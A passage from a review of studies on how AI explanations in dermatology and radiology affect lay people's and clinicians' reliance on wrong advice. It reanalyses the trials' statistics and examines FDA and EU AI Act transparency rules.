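| AI's prediction | Prediction alone | Heatmap | Similar photographs | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| Wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, text explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. The prediction alone therefore accounted for more than two-thirds of the 21.1-point loss. If both effects stayed the same size, text explanations would help lay people on average whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

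The extra harm from text is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between participants, it was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval from 13.7 points of harm to 1.3 points of benefit). The evidence is better that text made people follow the AI more closely in general. The gap between the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice was 11.3 points wider with text than without it (p = 0.032).

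Lay readers did not seem to use the quality of an explanation to judge whether the advice was right. Three dermatologists had rated how correct and informative each explanation was. In the paper's regression, wrong advice lowered accuracy by almost the same amount with poorly rated text as with well-rated text, a difference of about one point. Right advice raised accuracy by about 10 points more with poorly rated text than with well-rated text. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT account of the study, Zewe similarly reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. However, the good and poor texts accompanied different photographs, and lay people may have had more mistakes to correct on the photographs with poor texts.

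Almost all of the improvement in accuracy came from harmless moles (nevi), where it rose by 11.1 points, compared with 0.5 points for melanomas. The AI therefore helped mainly by reassuring people. False reassurance about a melanoma is much more dangerous than a false alarm about a harmless mole, but accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

### A mole explained as melanoma

One photograph showed a dysplastic nevus, a harmless mole that looks irregular. The classifier labelled it melanoma, and GPT-4V then described its symmetry, border and colour as signs of melanoma. It wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half."

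That may well be true of this mole. Asymmetry is common in both dysplastic nevi and melanomas, so it does little to distinguish them, just as an opacity did little to distinguish pneumonia from atelectasis in the invented case. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely made up clinical signs and more often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see.

The team's instructions to GPT-4V made this kind of text likely. The team gave it the diagnosis, asked for the reasons, and told it to follow the ABCDE rule but skip any criterion without visual evidence, list only criteria it was certain of, and write nothing else. For an asymmetrical mole with an even colour and a smooth border, a model following these instructions would mention the asymmetry and leave out the two features that point to a harmless mole. The team acknowledges that the prompt may also have made the text sound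 more confident.

The lay participants had just learned the ABCDE rule to recognise melanoma, so the text appeared to apply their lesson correctly. Xu and colleagues suggest that naming a feature also changes what people see. Someone who reads "irregular border" may look at a blurred edge again and decide it is irregular. This could explain why text misled people more than a heatmap, which names no feature, but the experiment did not test it.

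A physician who knows that dysplastic nevi are often asymmetrical could reject this explanation. The study cannot show whether the physicians would have rejected it, because they did not take the melanoma test.

### Physicians had few right answers to lose

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right for 11.5% of the photographs. With AI, this rose 21.5 points, to about 33%. Wrong AI predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by about two points at most, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise and training instead of the wrong advice.

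A drop in accuracy is a poor measure of resistance when accuracy starts as low as the physicians' did. With text explanations, lay people lost about 30% of their right answers (21.1 ÷ 69.7), assuming they were as accurate on the photographs the AI got wrong as on the rest. If physicians lost the same share, their accuracy would fall by only 3.5 points. If the physicians were split evenly, about 19 would have read text explanations in the human-first order, and they would have seen about 48 wrong predictions in total. Without the AI, they would have diagnosed five or six of those photographs correctly, so a 30% loss would be fewer than two answers.

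When the AI was wrong, physicians who read a text explanation did 2.8 points better than those who saw only the prediction, but the published confidence interval runs from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better. The 6.2 points of extra harm estimated for lay people is well inside that interval, so the experiment can't rule out similar harm to physicians.

Accuracy also does not capture most of the overreliance that could have occurred, because nearly nine in ten unaided diagnoses were wrong. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not change the accuracy figure. The paper includes photographs on which physicians followed a wrong prediction. Measuring how common this was would require counting how often physicians entered the AI's wrong diagnosis, as Spitzer and colleagues did with radiologists.

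In Zewe's account, Xu attributes the physicians' resilience to forming their own opinion first and then comparing the AI's reasons with what they know, which exposes the bad reasons. But the physicians' own diagnosis was usually wrong, so some of them may have rejected the AI's error and kept a mistaken diagnosis of their own.

The physicians were also reluctant to accept correct advice. The AI was right about roughly 80% of the photographs, but the physicians' overall accuracy was 33%, so they must have ranked the right diagnosis first in only about four in ten of the cases where the AI showed it to them. They often listed it second or third instead. A physician who treats all of the AI's suggestions this way will resist its mistakes without being any better at recognising them.

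Text explanations may have increased this caution. When the AI was right, physicians who read them gained 10.0 points less than those who saw only the prediction, although the difference was not statistically significant. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, which holds for their first diagnosis. But when Xu and colleagues counted all three diagnoses, physicians with heatmaps improved the most (by 48.8 points, versus 45.0 with the prediction alone and 36.9 with text).

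### Physicians and students on the same task

Comparing physicians with medical students is fairer, because both groups diagnosed the same kinds of photographs. Xu and colleagues counted participants as "deferential" if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. After adjustment, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among those who described themselves as more knowledgeable about skin disease.

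This measure mixes deference with lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly would miss two out of two photographs 78% of the time and three out of three 69% of the time, and would then count as deferential. A student who also ignored the AI but had an 8% chance would count as deferential six to nine percentage points more often. The reported gap between physicians and students is about that size, and the regression did not adjust for unaided accuracy.

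The same problem affects the finding that people who deferred to the AI were the weakest without it. Among lay people, unaided accuracy was 65.8% for deferential participants and 72.5% for the rest. If everyone had a 70% chance of being right about each of the 12 photographs and nobody changed an answer because of the AI, participants who missed both of the photographs that the AI got wrong would still count as deferential. Their unaided accuracy would average 58%, compared with 71% for everyone else, because the average includes the two mistakes that classified them as deferential. The definition alone can therefore produce a larger gap than the study found. Weak readers may well defer more, but showing this would require measuring how often they abandoned right answers.

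The regression shows no steady trend with clinical experience, although Columbia DBMI also describes resilience as increasing directly with it. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, the deferential share was 4.0 points lower among those with 5–10 years, 16.4 points lower among those with 10–20 years, and 3.1 points lower among those with more than 20. Some of these groups were probably small, so the irregular pattern doesn't rule out a real effect of experience.

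### Confidence after reading the text

When the AI was wrong, text explanations weakened the match between confidence and accuracy among lay people. They strengthened it among physicians, for whom the correlation was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with text. Text still did better than the other versions for physicians when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about their answers.

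The correlation between confidence and accuracy is the study's best evidence that text helped physicians, but it comes from few people. A correlation of 0.49 with the reported p-value of 0.010 implies about 26 data points, far fewer than the number of diagnoses, so each point is probably one physician. If so, the more confident physicians tended to be more accurate, but the result doesn't show that a physician could tell which of her own diagnoses were wrong. She would need to know that to decide when to order a biopsy or ask a colleague.

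Text also raised physicians' average confidence by 3.5 points, the largest increase of the four versions, although it improved their first diagnoses the least. The differences between versions were too small to be statistically reliable.

### Text before the physician's own diagnosis

Physicians' resistance may weaken when they see the AI's diagnosis before making their own. Xu and colleagues found that, among physicians who read text, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher in this order than when physicians made their diagnosis first. They attribute the difference to anchoring, in which people adjust too little from the first answer they see. They call their findings on order "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

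The 19-point difference is weak evidence, because with equal groups of about 19 physicians it amounts to roughly four people. After adjustment, the difference was 12.1 points and not significant (95% confidence interval −4.4 to 28.6, p = 0.150). The corresponding increases were 9.9 points for heatmaps and 9.0 for similar photographs, with no increase for the prediction alone, and none of these differences was significant. According to the supplement, order made no significant difference among physicians.

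The lay results were in the same direction. The deferential share was about 8 percentage points higher on average in the AI-first order, and the increase was similar for all four versions, so text was not especially harmful when it came first. None of these increases was statistically significant.

Order made almost no difference to final accuracy. Lay people in the two orders differed by 0.5 points and physicians by 2.0, both well within chance. Order could still do harm that overall accuracy hides, since the AI was right about most of the photographs and following it more closely would gain right answers as well as lose them. Anchoring remains a plausible danger for physicians, but this experiment provides only weak evidence of it.

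### Why studies of expertise disagree

Gaube and colleagues' 2023 experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, defined expertise by the task, so a physician could be an expert in medicine but not in reading X-rays. The physicians who weren't experts at the task benefited from explained advice. The lay people in the dermatology study also gained most from text when the AI was right. Both results suggest that explanations influence people more when they know less about the task. Because all the advice in Gaube and colleagues' experiment was correct, it cannot show whether the same physicians would have followed a wrong explanation.

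Other results conflict with the idea that medical expertise protects people. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues, in which AI misled medical experts outside dermatology. In the 2024 melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, AI also misled skin specialists, who chose between melanoma and nevus, as the lay people did. Wies and colleagues' counts for that study include 296 cases in which the AI was wrong. The clinicians diagnosed 146 of these correctly on their own and 101 with the AI's diagnosis and explanation, a fall of 15 percentage points. Lay people's accuracy fell by between 14.6 and 21.1 points.

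The two studies used different images and AI systems, and the clinicians gave their second answers at least two weeks after their first, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that expertise protects clinicians from wrong explanations, because that protection should have been clearest among specialists working in their own field.

The answer format probably explains much of the disagreement. When there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong diagnosis is right, so deferring to the AI's error always lowers accuracy. When physicians type in a diagnosis from hundreds of possibilities, those who reject the AI's error are usually still wrong, so deferring to it usually doesn't lower their accuracy. The same tendency to defer could therefore lower accuracy by 15 points in one test and by almost nothing in the other.

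Unaided skill matters for a similar reason. The 15 clinicians in the melanoma study who were more accurate than the AI had the most right answers to lose. When the AI was wrong, they went from 26 right answers out of 39 to 15, a fall of 28 percentage points. Part of this fall is probably chance, but it fits Khanna and colleagues' finding that wrong explanations did the most harm to students who were accurate but unsure. Those students had right answers but too little confidence to keep them.

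The order of advice is a less likely explanation, because Khanna and colleagues' students and the lay people who lost 21.1 points all answered before seeing any advice. Committing to an answer first may reduce deference, but it doesn't prevent it.

It also matters whom a study counts as an expert. The primary care physicians were experts compared with the lay public, but with an accuracy of 11.5%, few of them were experts at diagnosing these diseases from a photograph. Xu and colleagues recruited them through clinical networks and online platforms. The regression tables for physicians include an under-18 age group, so at least one participant either entered the wrong age or was not a physician. Self-rated knowledge of skin disease predicted a lower deferential share at least as well as being a physician did.

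Readers also needed task-specific knowledge to reject the explanation for the misdiagnosed mole. They had to know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. A short lesson on dysplastic nevi might have taught them this even if years of treating other conditions had not.

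## What helps clinicians catch a wrong explanation

A lesson on asymmetrical moles protects readers against only one mistake, and only if somebody has foreseen it. More general remedies change what clinicians see alongside the advice, or how much they expect of it. Clinicians may defer less to the advice if they commit to a diagnosis first. Text with a heatmap sometimes worked better than text alone, but there is little support so far for explaining only some of the advice. The evidence for most of the remaining remedies is weaker because researchers tested them on lay people, sometimes on non-medical tasks.

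### Example films instead of reasons

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, gave physicians a way to check an AI's diagnoses of chest X-rays. With each diagnosis, the AI showed four X-rays of other patients in whom physicians had confirmed that diagnosis. The physician using the AI had to recall what the disease looks like and decide whether the new X-ray matched.

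The 69 participants, 25 of them radiologists, each read 12 films and chose from 14 possible findings. They read three films without AI, three with only the AI's diagnosis, three with a diagnosis and an optional heatmap, and three with a diagnosis and the example films. The AI was right about two-thirds of the films. The table shows how often the physicians were right.

| AI's diagnosis | No AI | Diagnosis alone | With heatmap | With example films |
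|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 45% | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| Wrong | 24% | 27% | 25% | 27% |

The paper reports 70% overall accuracy with example films, but that figure fits only the films the AI got right. Across all films, accuracy was about 55% with examples and 52% with the diagnosis alone, and the whole difference came from films where the AI was right.

When the AI was wrong, the study found no difference with the examples, but it could easily have missed one. Each condition had only about 69 readings with wrong advice. If these were independent, the true effect of the examples could be anywhere from 15 points worse to 15 points better. Like the primary care physicians in the dermatology study, these physicians had few right answers that wrong advice could overturn.

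Solomon and colleagues recommend showing example films particularly to physicians who are unsure. Among low-confidence answers, about 30% were right with example films, compared with 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with a heatmap. But the physicians rated their confidence after seeing this material, so the examples may have changed which films they felt unsure about. If so, the three groups of low-confidence answers cover different films, and the comparison doesn't show that examples help an unsure physician.

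The method also has the same weakness as any system that shows similar cases for only one diagnosis. For the woman with the collapsed lung, showing four films of atelectasis alongside the four of pneumonia would give her physician a chance to notice the fissure. The study used films of masses, enlarged hearts, pneumothorax and fluid around the lung, and did not test showing films of a competing diagnosis.

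### Evidence next to the claim

A system can also show the evidence its explanation cites, such as a line from the patient's notes or the relevant part of the X-ray. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied this with 208 lay people who checked factual claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents behind the verdict, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

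One group read reasons for the model's verdict, another read reasons for its certainty or doubt, and a third read no reasons. Overall, participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The gap between these rates was 37 percentage points without reasons, 37 with reasons for the verdict and 39 with reasons for the certainty or doubt, so reasons hardly affected how well participants told right verdicts from wrong ones.

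Explanations reduced how much participants read. Of those given explanations, 55–57% opened every document, compared with 83% of those given none. Some participants used the explanations and the documents together, and one wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the AI's output. That may be true, but all three groups had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Its clearest lesson is about placement, since 64% of people opened every document when the evidence opened in the same window, while only 10–28% clicked in earlier studies that put it behind a link to another site.

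In a pilot, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The team then added a time limit and asked participants whether to use the AI's verdict, rather than whether the claim was true. A clinician who ignored the AI as the pilot participants did would be reading the X-ray without the AI's help. This is probably the safest way to use such a system, but it saves no time.

Showing evidence next to each claim should help clinicians catch invented findings, which made up about half of all errors in Wang and Li's tests. A physician who clicks on "opacity" and sees normal lung has caught the error. In the hypothetical case, however, the physician would see a real opacity, possibly in a crop that cuts off the fissure.

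### Splitting the advice by source

Some AI systems combine several kinds of data, such as an X-ray and a written history, into one recommendation. If the X-ray points to one diagnosis and the history to another, the clinician normally doesn't find out. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether showing people the assessment based on each kind of data helps them catch errors. Their 240 participants were lay people judging whether used cars were overpriced.

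GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both. All participants saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the two separate ones. Some participants in each half also received written explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined assessment was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate assessments agreed.

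Explanations made people follow correct advice more often (74.6%, up from 69.9%) but did not significantly change how often they overrode wrong advice (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without). Splitting the advice reduced overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.040), and the table shows that the drop came from cars on which the two assessments agreed.

| | Followed right advice: combined only | Followed right advice: split | Overrode wrong advice: combined only | Overrode wrong advice: split |
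|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The two assessments agreed equally often when the advice was right and when it was wrong, so their agreement was no evidence that the advice was right (a likelihood ratio of 1). Both also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. People still treated agreement as confirmation. Disagreement had no effect, although the team had expected it to make people more cautious.

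The estimates for wrong advice are based on 16 cars, eight with agreement and eight without, so other cars might have given different results. The group with both split advice and explanations was the most accurate, at 66.9%, but everyone would have done better by always accepting the AI's advice.

In a hospital, disagreement between a system's two assessments of a case might well be a sign that its advice is less reliable. Suppose the system is right in 750 of 1,000 cases, and its assessments agree in 80% of the cases it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. The assessments would then agree in 725 cases, and the system would be right in 600 of them (83%). They would disagree in the other 275, and the system would be right in only 150 of those (55%). A developer could measure these rates and print them next to the advice. Mishra and colleagues suggest stating what a disagreement means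 for reliability, or showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, but they tested neither approach.

### Warnings and disclosed limits

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments with students and lay people. Participants looked at pictures of cells in two colours and diagnosed an invented disease from whichever colour was more common. The AI gave wrong advice on ten of the 60 pictures, always those with one particular mix of colours. It gave no explanations, and anyone who looked carefully could see the error.

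In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the advice was wrong, that 80% was right, or neither. On the pictures with wrong advice, the error rate was 13% for students who read that 20% was wrong, 20% for those who read that 80% was right, and 29% for those who read neither. Students who read that 20% was wrong made significantly fewer errors than those who read neither, but only in the second half of the assisted trials. The difference between the two wordings was not significant. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong reduced errors from about 30% to 17%.

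The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that worked without AI. This time the warning hardly helped while the AI was on. When the AI's advice was wrong, warned participants made errors on 32% of the pictures and unwarned participants on 35%. People who worked without AI made errors on 4% of the same pictures.

The researchers then switched the AI off to see whether participants would keep making its mistake. Error rates were 15% for warned participants, 24% for unwarned participants and 6% for those who had never had AI. Vicente and Matute interpret this as evidence that the warning protected participants, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group without AI. But the warned group didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group either, and its error rate was exactly halfway between the other two.

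General warnings also don't identify which of the AI's answers are wrong. Participants in the first experiment who received no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but still followed its mistakes. Extra suspicion does no harm on easy pictures, because people can see the right answer for themselves. But a clinician with a difficult X-ray might respond to the same warning by rejecting good advice as well as bad.

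More specific disclosures describe where a system fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 lay people in the UK an AI system's scores and heatmaps for 15 skin lesions. Before starting, one group saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the prediction. Other groups saw good examples, bad examples, one of each or none.

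The participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy but made no diagnoses, so the study can't show whether the disclosure helped anyone catch an error. The disclosure changed ratings of individual predictions somewhat compared with the group that saw no examples, but not consistently.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the disclosures they had read beforehand. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched the AI's performance, and the disclosures for another 3%. Part of that difference comes from how the team measured the match. If two people both rate their trust at 70%, but one saw an AI that was right 70% of the time and the other saw one that was right 90% of the time, the first is perfectly calibrated and the second is 20 points off. In the raw trust ratings, the set of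 cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the disclosures for another 5.4%.

### Reasons for and against each diagnosis

Unlike these remedies, a design called evaluative AI shows clinicians the evidence for rival diagnoses. It gives evidence for and against each possibility and recommends none, so clinicians have to weigh the evidence themselves. Warren and colleagues describe this design but did not test it.

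In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, a ranked list of five diagnoses did badly. The list gave reasons in favour of each diagnosis, but such reasons don't tell a reader which finding would rule one out. The ranking also gave readers an answer. The trial doesn't show whether arguments against each diagnosis would help.

Developers could combine this design with software that checks each claim against the image. The finding stated in the woman's case is real, so the check would help there only if the software also looked for the findings expected with atelectasis. The results of *Med-StepBench* suggest that the checking model should not receive the written rationale.

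### The X-ray case under two designs

Suppose first that the system splits its advice by source. The woman's physician would see something like this:

- from the X-ray: pneumonia, because of an opacity at the left lung base
- from the history: atelectasis, because she became breathless two days after abdominal surgery
- combined advice: pneumonia

The physician now knows that half of the system's evidence favours a rival diagnosis. She might go back to the film to look for something that distinguishes the two diagnoses. But the display doesn't show her what to look for, and in the car experiment people who saw a conflict like this overrode wrong advice no more often than people who didn't. The history also includes a fever. If the system had treated the fever as a sign of infection, both lines would read "pneumonia", and the agreement would probably reassure her.

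In the second design, the system lists the findings that matter and how common each is under both diagnoses. The percentages are the invented ones used earlier.

| Finding | If pneumonia | If atelectasis | On this film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity at the lung base | 80% | 70% | Present |
| Fissure pulled towards the opacity | 10% | 60% | Please check |

The physician can quickly see from the first row that the opacity barely helps distinguish the two diseases. She can use the second row to decide where to look, even if the system missed the displaced fissure, because the row is based on medical knowledge of the diseases rather than on the film. When she finds the displacement, the probability of pneumonia falls from 0.33 to about 0.08.

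This design can fail too. If the system filled in the last cell itself and wrongly reported a normal fissure, the probability of pneumonia would instead rise from 0.33 to 0.52, because a normal fissure is 2.25 times as likely under pneumonia (0.9) as under atelectasis (0.4). Such misreadings happen, as with the models that missed every pneumothorax in Kale and Bajwa's tests, so it seems safer to leave the decisive cell to the physician. The table also omits diagnoses that nobody thought to include, such as a blood clot in the lung, which can cause breathlessness after surgery.

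Someone also has to supply the percentages. Good figures exist for only some findings, and a language model asked for the rest might invent them. Clinicians could find a table of invented numbers more persuasive than a written explanation.

### What the US rules assume

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including much medical software. A 2016 law exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) gives the agency's interpretation of the exemption. This guidance replaced a version issued earlier that month and is not legally binding.

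Software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

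Under the first criterion, the system in the invented case remains a device under FDA oversight, however well it explains itself. So do the systems for X-rays and skin lesions in the trials, because the FDA counts photographs as medical images when software analyses them for a medical purpose. The exemption matters for software that works from written information, such as a tool that recommends an antidepressant from a patient's history.

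Under the January guidance, the fourth criterion involves stating the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and explaining in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Katten, another law firm, mentions information about the individual patient, including relevant unknowns. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is.

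A description of the patient population resembles the disclosures in Ventura and colleagues' study. A hospital can learn from it that nobody validated the system on patients like its own, but not that the system is wrong about a particular patient. Information about the relevant unknowns is closer to the "please check" cell in the table. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the new text more explicitly permits software to output a single recommendation. Such software need not name an alternative diagnosis.

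### What the European rules assume

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the people and organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Instructions must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks, but the article doesn't prescribe a particular form of explanation. Article 14 also requires human oversight. As Vicente and Matute summarise it, the design must help the person in charge understand the system's strengths and limits and stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much.

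These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that EU lawmakers postponed the starting date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, but kept AI devices under both the AI Act's high-risk rules and medical device law. Industry associations had wanted only medical device law to apply. Another law firm, CMS, says the European Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidance on following both sets of rules without duplication.

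Other transparency duties, which are easily confused with those in Article 13, have applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that they apply whatever a system's risk class. They include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, which does not help a physician check a diagnosis.

### The case for these provisions

The best argument for both sets of rules is that an explanation gives clinicians something to check. A physician who sees only the word "pneumonia" can either repeat the whole diagnosis or trust the system. If she also sees "because of an opacity at the left lung base", she can at least check whether the opacity exists. In the non-medical experiment where explanations made the AI's mistakes obvious, people stopped accepting those mistakes.

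Transparency also has uses that don't depend on a physician noticing an error in time. A hospital can compare a system's validation data with its own patients before buying it, and investigators can examine the stated basis of a decision after a patient comes to harm. The trials' disappointing results aren't evidence against these benefits, because the trials did not measure them.

The trials are evidence against the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation won't rely on it too much. In Khanna and colleagues' trial, students could compare each explanation with the written case line by line, but explanations of wrong advice still misled them. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, flawed suggestions harmed physicians' reasoning even though the physicians were free to ignore them. Neither trial tested software built to meet the FDA's criterion, and the first used students,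 but both involved the kind of text-based advice that the exemption could cover.

The fourth criterion is worded in terms of what the software is for and does not cover how often clinicians actually reject a wrong recommendation. A developer who fully intends to support independent review could supply a clear, relevant and truthful explanation that is much like the sentence about the opacity. The rules could require more than that without requiring perfect explanations, for instance by making developers state which findings would count against the recommendation.

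Clinicians also need time to review the basis of a recommendation. Readers in Kayser and colleagues' trial spent only a few extra seconds on it, even when the explanation was poor. A physician whose patient is struggling to breathe may have no time to examine the basis of the advice, even if all of it is on the screen, so the FDA has good reason to take urgency into account.
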